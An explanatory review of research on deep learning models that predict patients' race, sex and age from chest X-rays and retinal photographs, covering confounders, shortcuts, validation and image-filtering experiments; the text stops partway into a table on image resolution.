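# How AI models read race, sex and age from medical images: new biological signal or shortcut

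## What the models do, and the terms needed to discuss it

Deep learning models are programs that learn a task from labelled examples instead of following written rules. In medical imaging they usually learn to detect disease, but researchers have also trained them to predict facts about the patient, and two of the results surprised clinicians who work with these images. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reported that models could estimate a person's age to within about three years, and predict sex with high accuracy, from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that models could predict a patient's self-reported race (the racial category a patient gives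 or has on record) from a chest X-ray, even on images from hospitals outside their training data.

Specialists had not thought either task possible. Gichoya and colleagues describe a tacit belief, common among radiologists, that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) call the retinal result "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. Some tests support these impressions. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years in chest imaging, to identify the sex, age and race of the patients in 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better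 than guessing on race. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) cite psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell sex from the retina at better than chance.

The comparison is a little unfair to radiologists. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no practice at the task, whereas a model usually trains on thousands of labelled examples. Their test therefore measures what clinicians pick up in ordinary work, not how much they could learn with training.

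A model that accurately predicts race, sex or age from a medical image could be responding to a feature of the body, a trace of how the patient has lived, a by-product of the equipment, or anything else that alters the image. Because its accuracy does not show which, how the images are made matters more here than in most uses of the technology.

### Making a chest X-ray

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is an image made by sending X-rays through the chest to a detector on the other side. Air-filled lung lets most of the rays through and looks dark, while bone and the heart absorb more and look pale. In the standard view, called posteroanterior (PA), the beam enters through the patient's back. Patients too ill for this usually get an anteroposterior (AP) image, taken at the bedside with a portable machine, in which the beam enters from the front.

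The choice between a front-to-back (AP) and a back-to-front (PA) view changes the image considerably. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* explains that the heart lies close to the front wall of the chest, so it casts a wider shadow when the beam enters from the front. In an AP view the X-ray tube is also closer than the 180 to 200 cm usual for a PA view, which enlarges both the heart and the chest, and patients ill enough to need an AP view often cannot take a full breath and hold it. Posture also affects the image. The review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays* notes that in a PA image, the heart looks larger if the patient is turned to the left.

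Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, stresses that the direction of the X-ray beam is closely related to the patient's condition. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is weighted towards intensive-care and emergency patients. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed frontal X-rays from this collection, of which 60.5% were portable AP (front-to-back) images.

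Staff also choose an exposure. The tube voltage sets how penetrating the rays are, and a grid of thin absorbing strips in front of the detector can catch rays that the body has scattered. *Optimisation in general radiography* records that British practice changed from 65–70 kV without a grid to 110–130 kV with one. The older settings give good detail in the lung, while the newer ones show the dense middle of the chest better.

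Software then turns the detector's readings into a viewable picture. A contrast window selects the range of readings to spread between black and white, and anything outside that range becomes solid black or white. Histogram equalisation redistributes the grey levels so that the picture uses the whole range. One variant, CLAHE, works tile by tile and caps the adjustment to avoid amplifying noise. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tested whether CLAHE changes what a model learns about race in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Depending on these processing choices, two hospitals can store quite different files for the same chest. Exposure, machine, patient position and contrast settings are together called acquisition factors.

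### Making a fundus photograph

A fundus camera shines light through the pupil and photographs what the retina reflects back. The round colour picture shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the macula, which serves sharp central vision and has the fovea at its centre; and the arteries and veins that arch around the macula. The operator can centre the picture on the disc or the macula, or aim at the periphery. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared models across these fields of view because some capture more than others of the features that might differ between men and women.

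Equipment and conditions also vary, as in the two collections Poplin and colleagues used. UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers, took its pictures with a single model of Topcon camera. EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, gathered pictures from clinics with several makes of camera, and staff had dilated the pupil for only about 40% of the pictures.

Many retinal photographs are of poor quality. Korot and colleagues had retina specialists check image quality and discarded about a third of the pictures in each of their two test sets. Poor quality can itself be a clue to age. Pupils narrow with age and the lens yellows and clouds, so an older person's retina tends to look dimmer and hazier. A model could in principle estimate age partly from these changes in the pupil and lens rather than from the retina.

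### Training, AUC and validation

An image classifier is a series of arithmetic operations that turns pixel values into a prediction. The operations use adjustable numbers called weights, 22 million of them in the network that Poplin and colleagues used. Training starts from random weights. The program makes a prediction for one image, compares it with the known label ("female", say) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for many images, and with enough varied data the network also predicts well for images not used in training. No one specifies which features the network should use. Training adjusts the weights to use any pixel pattern that reduces the error, whether the pattern comes from a blood vessel or a hospital's contrast setting.

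Most of the studies report their results as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model scores six X-rays for how likely the patient is to be recorded as Black. The three Black patients get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three White patients get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a Black patient with a White one. The model scores the Black patient higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but classifying them also requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this model classifies only four of the six correctly.

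Researchers test a model on images they kept out of its training. Internal validation uses images from the same dataset as the training images, while external validation uses images from a different dataset, typically from another hospital or population. For example, Korot and colleagues' sex classifier was right for 86.5% of its UK Biobank test images but only 78.6% of images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where more than 40% of the photographs showed disease at the fovea. It was right for 85.4% of the Moorfields photographs without such disease, so disease probably explains more of the drop than the change of camera does.

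A model that passes external validation does not rely solely on the quirks of one site, but it may still rely on something many sites share, such as the practice of X-raying the sickest patients from the front.

### Confounders, shortcuts and encoding

A confounder is a variable that is linked to both the image and the label and can produce an association between them. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, contains several. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collection's Black patients averaged 56 years of age and its White patients 64, and that 33% of Black patients' scans were labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), compared with 41% of White patients' scans. Age and fluid both show in an X-ray, so a model that detected only these would predict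 race in this collection somewhat better than chance.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is meant to measure. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from, which works as long as one hospital has more pneumonia than another. Confounding is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is a feature that a particular model relies on. Race can be a shortcut too. It is the label that the model is supposed to predict in Gichoya and colleagues' experiments, but a model built to find pneumonia should not rely on it.

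It is harder than it looks to establish whether a diagnostic model relies on race. The layers of a network reduce an image to a list of numbers, its internal features, and a final layer weighs those numbers to produce the output. Race is *encoded* if it can be predicted from the internal features. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small new classifier trained on the features of the trained network, which is kept frozen.

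Glocker and colleagues explain why recovering information from a model with a probe does not prove that the model uses it. In an example adapted from theirs, a network describes each object by two numbers, whose sum reveals its colour and whose difference reveals its shape. A final layer built to name colours uses only the sum, but a probe can still recover shape from the two numbers. Solving one task partly solves the other only when colour and shape are correlated in the data, for example when most blue objects are crosses. Glocker and colleagues consider a disease model potentially safe if its final layer ignores race in the same way, even though a probe would find race in the model.

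### Race, sex and age as things to predict

Self-reported race differs from genetic ancestry, which describes the populations a person descends from, as traced through DNA. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they cite research that found more genetic variation within races than between them. Their labels came from patients' reports and records, not from DNA. A model that predicts these labels well is detecting something correlated with the social category, which may or may not be related to ancestry.

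The race labels are also rough. Staff at Beth Israel Deaconess record race at each admission. Kim and colleagues assigned each patient the most frequently recorded category, then merged the categories into four. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), which used records from the same hospital, cautions that the criteria for assigning race may have influenced those records. Gichoya and colleagues did not know the race of 28% of CheXpert patients, and they left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently. Of the five X-ray collections Yang and colleagues assembled from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race.

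Labels for sex and age are more reliable than labels for race. UK Biobank took sex from a central registry, allowed participants to update the entry, and separately determined genetic sex. In Korot and colleagues' test set, recorded and genetic sex disagreed for one image, and the model's prediction matched the genetic sex. One image proves little, but no comparable check exists for race. Poplin and colleagues had to calculate age in UK Biobank from year of birth alone, so a label can be off by up to a year, which is small next to the model's typical error of three years.

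A biologist would also expect to find clearer signs of age and sex than of race in medical images. Age alters vessels, bone and the lens of the eye. Ophthalmologists had measured average differences between men's and women's retinas by hand. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) lists a more oval optic disc and higher green and blue intensities in women, and reports that a simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. The deep learning result for sex thus extends a known pattern. For race, Gichoya and colleagues mention studies that found higher average bone density in Black than in White patients, and possible differences in build and breast density, but these are average differences between groups that overlap heavily.

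### Where the signal could come from

Several possible origins of the signal have to be distinguished. The most obvious is anatomy and physiology, such as the shape of the optic disc, bone density, or the distribution of fat and muscle. Such a signal would be biological in the ordinary sense, but for race, whether it reflects ancestry would still be a separate question.

Disease and living conditions also change the body. Heart disease is more common among Black than White patients in the United States and can enlarge the heart's outline. Gichoya and colleagues considered environmental stress and exposures at work, which build up over a lifetime. An X-ray may record these changes accurately, and a model that detects them would be responding to a real feature of the patient that arises from circumstances.

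Acquisition factors are features of an image that come from how it was taken rather than from the patient's body. If one group more often has its X-rays taken at the bedside, or attends clinics with older cameras, a model can predict the group from the traces the equipment leaves in the image.

The mix of hospitals in a dataset can produce a strong signal even with no difference between patients. If two hospitals of equal size had patients who were 70% and 10% Black, with everyone else White, a model that recognised only which hospital an image came from would reach an AUC of 0.81 for race in the pooled data. Real collections differ about as widely. Black patients make up 47% of Gichoya and colleagues' chest X-ray set from Emory University in Atlanta and 5% of CheXpert. Among the retinal collections, UK Biobank is about 91% White and EyePACS about 58% Hispanic. Poplin and colleagues scored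 these two separately when they tested whether a model could infer ethnicity. Separate scoring removes the camera as a clue in UK Biobank, where it never varies, but not in EyePACS, which includes images from several makes of camera.

These origins can act together, and one can mask another. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to leave bed, and those machines produce different-looking images, so a difference in health between groups can reach the model as a difference in how staff took the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), a study of heart MRI, found that networks predicting race responded most strongly to regions outside the heart, including both a feature of the body, fat under the skin, and image artefacts.

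A signal can be new to clinicians and still be a confounder. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the grey levels of an X-ray reveal race, apart from any structure it shows. Radiologists adjust brightness and contrast as they view an image and have little reason to treat the overall spread of grey as a finding, so a signal there would be new to them. The grey levels might differ because one group's tissue absorbs X-rays differently, or because staff used a portable machine more often for that group. Radiologists would have missed the difference in either case.

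## Prediction studies: how accurately models read race, sex and age

The most direct way to test whether an image carries information about a patient's race, sex or age is to train a model to predict these attributes and score it on new images. Studies that do this differ considerably in how many patients they included and in whether they also tested the model on images from elsewhere.

### Race from chest X-rays

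To study race prediction, Gichoya and colleagues used three sets of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a private set from Emory (90,518). MIMIC-CXR was 17% Black, 64% White and 4% Asian. CheXpert had few Black patients but the largest share of Asian patients, 11%, and Emory had slightly more Black patients than White.

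They trained a network on each set and tested it on all three. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, explain how they scored a model that sorts patients into three groups: they compared each group in turn with the other two combined. These are the AUCs for Black patients in the journal version:

| Network trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
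|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

Accuracy hardly drops when a network is tested at another hospital. The Boston network was as accurate in Atlanta as in Boston, although the share of Black patients was nearly three times as high in Atlanta. Results for Asian patients were a little weaker, with the Boston and Stanford networks both scoring about 0.91 at Emory. The Stanford network was trained on more Asian patients than any other, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the weaker results.

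Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the models do not depend on local quirks in how a hospital takes its X-rays. This conclusion is fair for quirks peculiar to one hospital, but not for practices that all three hospitals may share as large American academic centres.

An AUC of 0.98 does not mean that the model gets the race of 98% of patients right, and the reliability of a prediction that a patient is Black depends on the share of patients who are Black. Suppose that, at some threshold, the model flags 93% of Black patients and wrongly flags 7% of everyone else, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.98 allows. If half the patients are Black, about 93% of those flagged will be Black. If 5% are Black, as in CheXpert, 1,000 patients include 50 who are Black, of whom the model flags about 46, and 950 who are not, of whom it flags about 66. Most of the flagged patients are then not Black, even though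 the signal is equally strong in both cases.

### Race from other images

The same team also tested other parts of the body, classifying patients only as Black or White because these datasets had too few Asian patients. For chest CT, which images the chest in slices, they trained a network on scans from 512 participants in an American lung cancer screening trial. The network reached an AUC of 0.92 on single slices and 0.96 when they averaged its predictions across each patient's slices. On whole scans from outside the trial, it scored 0.87 at Emory and 0.90 at Stanford, though the Stanford set included only 23 Black patients.

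Neck X-rays from 997 Emory patients gave an AUC of about 0.91. For hand X-rays from 691 people, one table in the paper lists an AUC of 0.91 and another lists 0.87. The hand test set included only about 140 people, so either figure is uncertain.

Mammograms gave the lowest AUC, 0.78 for a single image and 0.81 for all of a woman's images together. The paper's abstract lists the 0.81 among its externally validated results, but all the mammograms in the study came from Emory. Lack of data does not explain the lower figure, since the mammogram set had 27,160 women, split almost evenly between Black and White, while the CT network learned from about 400 people. The AUC is compatible with two other explanations. A breast image may contain less that differs between the groups than an image showing bone, muscle and lung, or staff may take mammograms in a more uniform way, which would leave fewer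 traces of equipment and position for a network to pick up.

### The conflicting result from Michigan

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Their patients were 1,296 people in hospital with acute respiratory failure, 9% of them Black. They suspected that the model was inferring race from age, because a network can read age from an X-ray and age alone predicted race in their cohort with an AUC of 0.61.

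Gichoya and colleagues attribute the low figure to transfer learning, in which a network trains on one dataset and then adapts to another. The Michigan network was first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and they suggest that adjusting only its final layers to the new patients, with mismatched labels, reduced its performance.

This explanation is not very convincing. Jabbour and colleagues report initialising the race model on those two collections, but the only experiment in which they describe tuning just the last layer is a separate one on diagnosing heart failure. Models with the same starting point and the same patients reached an AUC of 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity, so transfer learning would have to have harmed the prediction of race far more than the prediction of sex or obesity.

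Sample size probably mattered more. After the researchers set aside patients for testing and tuning, about 75 Black patients remained for training, compared with more than 5,000 in MIMIC-CXR. Age prediction was also worse in the small cohort, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.90 and 0.95 in the large collections. But the hand X-ray network trained on fewer than 500 people and predicted race much better, perhaps because about half of them were Black. The Michigan patients were also all gravely ill, and their lung disease may have obscured features visible in other people.

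Gichoya and colleagues had no access to the Michigan images, so they could not check. Even without that check, a high AUC on new patients is stronger evidence than a low one, because it shows that the images contain the information. A low AUC shows only that a particular network, with a particular set of images, failed to find it.

### Sex and age from chest X-rays

Sex is the easiest of the three attributes for models to predict. Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC that rounds to 1.00 on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Models trained on 55,174 MIMIC-CXR images reached 0.999 on held-out images and at least 0.994 on two outside collections. The radiologists in Yang and colleagues' test were also fairly good at the task, and breast tissue is visible on many X-rays, though Jabbour and colleagues thought the task difficult for people and found their models' accuracy somewhat surprising.

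Results for children fit an anatomical explanation of how models read sex from chest X-rays. A network trained on the 112,120 frontal X-rays of ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 1.0 for sex, but the AUC for children alone was 0.91. Some of the differences that models use therefore seem to develop at puberty, although a network for children also has fewer images to learn from. The adult signal also held on 662 X-rays from China, with an AUC of 0.98.

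Age results are harder to summarise because researchers split patients at different ages. In the ChestX-ray14 work, networks separated adults from under-18s with an AUC of 0.99, and children under 11 from older ones with 0.96. On the Chinese images, the adult-or-child AUC fell to 0.91. Jabbour and colleagues instead split their patients at about the median age, 60 or 63 depending on the collection, and got AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95. None of these figures measures how many years off a model's age estimate would be. They also depend heavily on the cutoff, because patients just either side of it are harder to tell apart than patients decades apart.

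### American models on foreign X-rays

Testing a model on images from a hospital in another country is more demanding than testing it on images from another American hospital, because the patients, the machines and the meaning of the labels can all change. In *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 conference abstract, Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained separate networks to predict sex, age and race on X-rays from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, then applied them to seven collections from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam.

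Predictions of sex and age generalized well to foreign collections. The AUC for sex was above 0.98 in the United States and above 0.90 in most of the foreign collections. The team divided age into five bands, most of them twenty years wide, and the AUC for age was above 0.80 in both settings.

The networks' race predictions did not generalise to patients outside the United States. Within the United States, the AUC for race was above 0.82, lower than Gichoya and colleagues' figures, possibly because Bachina and colleagues kept Hispanic patients as a fourth group. They had no race labels for the foreign patients, so they compared the networks' predictions with national census figures. In the Asian countries, over 99% of the population would count as "Asian" under US census categories, so a network that recognised the category should have assigned it to almost everyone. The predictions differed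 substantially from the census figures. Bachina and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict race from a chest X-ray may not reflect a marker that holds outside a particular cultural context.

A bodily feature shared by everyone the US census would call Asian should also have been detectable in Japan or Vietnam, so the networks probably learned something narrower, such as features of the particular people labeled Asian in American hospitals, or of how those hospitals X-ray them. "Asian" in Boston covers a different mix of ancestries from the population of any one Asian country. Poor image quality abroad cannot fully explain the result, because the sex networks still worked on the same images.

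The comparison is stricter for race than for sex, though. The team measured sex prediction by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. For race, it counted the categories the networks assigned, which also depend on how common each category was in training. Only about 4% of MIMIC-CXR patients are Asian, so a network trained there assigns that label only when the evidence is strong. It could mislabel many patients in Tokyo even if the images contained a usable signal. The census is a rougher check for Brazil and Spain, where hospital patients may not match the national population. The result counts against race as a universal imaging marker, but datasets from abroad that record patients' race would be a better test.

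### Age and sex from the retina

The retinal work began with far more data. Poplin and colleagues trained their models on almost 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients, most of them from EyePACS, the American diabetic screening service. They tested the models on 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers and 999 EyePACS patients.

For sex the AUC was 0.97 in both groups. For quantities such as age, they reported the average size of the error and set it beside the error from giving everyone the group's average value:

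| Quantity | Model's average error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Age, EyePACS (years) | 3.42 | 8.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 6.42 | 7.83 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar (%) | 1.39 | 1.67 |

The model's blood pressure error of 11 mmHg (11.23 in the paper's abstract) has to be compared with the error from guessing, shown in the right-hand column. Compared with guessing, the model cut the error by more than half for age, about a fifth for blood pressure and barely a tenth for body mass index. Predicted systolic pressure also stopped rising once the true value passed about 150 mmHg, so the model was least informative about the patients with the highest pressures. The AUC for current smoking was 0.71, well above chance but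 far below the AUC for sex.

The team also predicted ethnicity and scored the predictions with kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The correction is necessary in UK Biobank, where a model that always answered "White" would be right for about 90% of people but get a kappa of zero. The network scored 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS.

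Poplin and colleagues used two test sets, each from a programme that had also supplied training images, so neither is external validation in the usual sense. They describe the test sets as independent, and no patient appears in both training and testing. In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that no one had yet replicated the result for sex.

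Replications followed quickly. That same month Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex and an average age error of 2.78 years in 3,000 Qatari citizens. They had far fewer people than Poplin's team but combined four photographs of each person, two per eye. In Singapore, Betzler and colleagues used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults from three ethnic groups. Their AUC for sex was 0.87 from one photograph and 0.94 when they averaged over all of a person's photographs.

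Korot and colleagues reached 0.93 with 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, using a tool that builds the network automatically, without any coding. Their result suggests that finding the signal takes no special expertise in machine learning.

### How well the retinal predictions travel

UK Biobank recruited relatively healthy volunteers, who differ from the patients eye clinics see. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, trained and tested models on 135,667 fundus photographs from a mixed clinical population. The models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 and age with an average error of 6.3 years, nearly twice the error Poplin's team reported.

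Some of the gap in age error may come from the narrow age range in UK Biobank, which recruited people aged 40 to 69. Errors can be larger in a clinic that treats all ages. Age range cannot explain the fall in accuracy for sex, which eye disease and poorer photographs are more likely to have caused. With optical coherence tomography, a scan that records the layers of the retina in depth, the same team reached 0.90 for sex and cut the age error to 4.5 years. The clinical patients' eyes therefore held more information about sex and age than the models extracted from the photographs.

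Korot and colleagues' classifier also lost accuracy at Moorfields Eye Hospital, and the drop was larger for one sex than for the other, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its sensitivity (the share of one sex that it labelled correctly) fell from 88.8% to 83.9%, and its specificity (the equivalent share for the other sex) fell from 83.6% to 72.2%.

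The broadest test across populations is *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*, by Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020). They used 236,257 photographs from seven groups: two health screening centres in South Korea, a study in Beijing, three in Singapore, and UK Biobank. They trained 47 models, each to predict a different characteristic, from age and sex to liver function. For continuous quantities they reported R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

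For height, R² was 0.42 on people from the same source as the training images, but between 0.08 and 0.28 on outside groups. For body weight, it fell from 0.36 to between 0.04 and 0.19. For creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, it fell from 0.38 to as little as 0.01. The models did worst in the European group, and they could not predict 37 of the 47 quantities well in any outside group. Rim and colleagues therefore claim only that the method may be useful in populations of similar ethnic background.

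Predictions of sex were more reliable in outside groups. The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.91 for sex in Rim and colleagues' outside groups. It also notes that most studies of sex prediction tested their models only on data from the same source.

One reason for the difference may be that the weaker predictions depend on the stronger ones. Gerrits and colleagues found that age and sex partly account for their models' predictions of blood pressure and other risk factors. Height could work in the same way. Men are taller on average, so a model that identifies a retina as male can predict an above-average height without detecting anything about height itself. In a country where both men and women are taller, the same prediction is too low, and R² falls even though the model identifies sex just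 as well.

### Newer models

Poplin's figure for age is no longer the best for UK Biobank. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* uses RETFound, a foundation model for the retina, which learned general features from a very large number of images and can be adapted to a task with a smaller, labelled set. Researchers split 130,360 UK Biobank photographs into five parts and predicted age in each part with a model adapted on the other four. The average error was 2.99 years for one photograph and 2.85 years after averaging each person's photographs. Separate models for women and men did almost equally well. The model also generalised to the Rotterdam Study, an outside dataset.

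Foundation models seem to have improved retinal age prediction only modestly. The error is about five months smaller than Poplin's 3.26 years, and Gerrits and colleagues had already reported 2.78 years in Qatar in 2020 with an ordinary network, though in a different population.

Ordinary networks had already reached 0.98 for race and 1.00 for sex on the large American chest X-ray collections, leaving little room for improvement. Kim and colleagues' 2026 work on chest X-ray foundation models focuses on what the models encode rather than on predicting race or sex more accurately.

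### Insurance status from an X-ray

Networks can predict facts about a patient besides race, sex and age. Jabbour and colleagues also trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict whether a patient had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes (AUC 0.70), and whether the patient was married (AUC 0.65). Other networks trained on the same collection predicted insurance status with an AUC of 0.71, and 0.68 on outside images, so the signal passes external validation.

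Jabbour and colleagues tested whether their network could be predicting patients' insurance indirectly, through age. Age alone, with no image, predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the network's. It predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.58. A network that had learned to estimate age, perhaps from the bones, would therefore predict insurance as well as theirs did.

A model's AUC for race could arise indirectly in the same way. Age alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.98, but some combination of illness, body build, hospital and equipment might account for part of it. A prediction study cannot separate these factors, however many images it uses.

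Researchers also trained these networks only to predict race, sex or age. The 0.98 for race is therefore closer to an upper limit on the racial information a diagnostic model could pick up than to an estimate of what any such model uses.

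## Experiments that blur, filter or cut up the image

Researchers can test where a signal comes from by damaging the image in a controlled way and checking whether a network can still predict race. Cutting out the collarbones should remove a signal confined to them, and blurring should remove one that lies only in fine texture. Gichoya and colleagues ran a long series of these experiments on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection of chest X-rays, and the supplementary tables of the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues list the detailed figures. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, ran similar tests on photographs of infants' retinas, removing colour, brightness and the width of the blood vessels.

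### Retrained networks and fixed networks

Researchers can run this kind of experiment in two ways, which support different conclusions. They can train and test a new network on altered images, or they can test a network already trained on intact images on altered ones, without changing its weights.

Researchers can test an already trained network on altered images to measure what that network relies on, or train a new network on them to measure what information they still contain. Suppose that both the shoulders and the ribs in a chest X-ray reveal race, and that a network trained on whole X-rays depends only on the shoulders. If researchers black out the shoulders and test that network, its AUC falls to about 0.5. If they instead train a new network on the blacked-out images, it learns to use the ribs and may predict race almost as well as the original network did on whole X-rays.

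Retraining a network on altered images and testing a fixed network, one trained only on whole images, can both mislead. Altering an image can add information, for example when the edge of a mask traces the outline of an organ, and a retrained network can learn from that edge. A fixed network can fail on altered images because they look unlike its training images. The clearest result is a high score from a fixed network, because something it learned to use in whole images must have survived the alteration.

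Since Gichoya and colleagues trained all these networks to predict race, "relies on" here means relies on for that task, not for diagnosis.

### Filtering by frequency

A row of four pixels with brightness 5, 3, 5 and 3 is an average of 4 plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. A low-pass filter removes the rapid wave and leaves 4, 4, 4, 4, a blurred version of the row. A high-pass filter removes the average and leaves +1, −1, +1, −1, which keeps the edges but loses the overall brightness.

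The Fourier transform extends this idea to a whole image, describing it as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Each wave has a coefficient that records its strength and position. The network in these experiments takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, each of which has 50,176 coefficients. Software usually arranges the coefficients in a square, with the average brightness of the image at the centre, the broadest waves around it and the finest at the edges.

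Banerjee and colleagues filtered the X-rays in four steps:

1. They applied the Fourier transform to each image.
2. For a low-pass filter, they set every coefficient outside a central circle of diameter *d* to zero. For a high-pass filter, they set every coefficient inside the circle to zero.
3. They applied the inverse transform, which turns the remaining coefficients back into a picture.
4. They trained a new network on the filtered pictures and tested it on other filtered pictures.

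The fourth step makes these retraining experiments, which measure the information left in the image.

A low-pass filter of diameter 10 covers an area of π × 5², or about 79, so it keeps about 79 of the 50,176 coefficients, or 0.16%. The finest wave it keeps repeats only five times across the picture, so nothing narrower than a large part of the chest remains distinct. A high-pass filter of diameter 100 removes about 7,850 coefficients, or 16%, and keeps only waves that repeat at least once every four or five pixels.

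The preprint's methods section defines *d* as a diameter, but the caption of the figure with the low-pass and high-pass results gives it as the radius of the mask. The shares of coefficients below assume *d* is a diameter. If it is a radius, they are four times as large, so a low-pass filter of size 10 keeps 0.6% of the coefficients and a high-pass filter of size 100 removes 63%.

With low-pass filtering, the AUC stayed high until the filter's diameter fell to about 10, when the image also looked badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, the AUC stayed high up to a diameter of 100. The radiologists on the team found this striking because they could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays.

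A high-pass filter removes the large differences in brightness that make a chest recognisable and leaves slight variations around a uniform grey. The result looks nearly blank to a person but may still contain the edges of ribs and vessels. A network can use such small differences because it can learn weights large enough to amplify them.

The team also tried two filters based on a ring between two circles. A band-pass filter keeps only the ring, and a notch filter removes the ring and keeps the rest. The table shows the AUC for telling White patients from all others, with the ring's approximate share of the coefficients:

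| Ring (inner to outer diameter) | Share of coefficients | AUC with only this ring | AUC with this ring removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.8% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 4.9% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 to 100 | 6.8% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 to 125 | 8.8% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125 to 150 | 10.8% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 to 150 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A network can predict fairly well from almost any ring of frequencies and doesn't depend on any single narrow one. The ring from 10 to 25 contains only about 400 coefficients, yet a network trained on it alone reached an AUC of 0.86. Removing that ring lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, because the other frequencies contain much the same information. Removing everything between 10 and 150 caused the largest loss, but a network still reached 0.82 using the few coefficients at the centre and the finest detail at the edges.

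The signal is also spread unevenly across spatial frequencies. The ring from 125 to 150 has thirteen times as many coefficients as the ring from 10 to 25 but gives a much lower AUC. Fine detail therefore contains information about race, but less per coefficient than broader structure.

The baseline for these scores is the same type of network trained on intact images, for which the preprint lists an AUC of 0.94 for White patients. No filtered score exceeds 0.91, even when the filter removes frequencies that seem not to matter, so the baseline for this batch of experiments may have been nearer 0.91. Both figures are below the 0.98 that the team's best network reached on the same collection.

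### Shrinking the image

Reducing the number of pixels also removes fine detail. Banerjee and colleagues resized the X-rays to twelve resolutions, from 512 by 512 pixels down to 4 by 4, and trained a new network at each. For Black patients the AUC changed as follows:

| Pixels per side | 512 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
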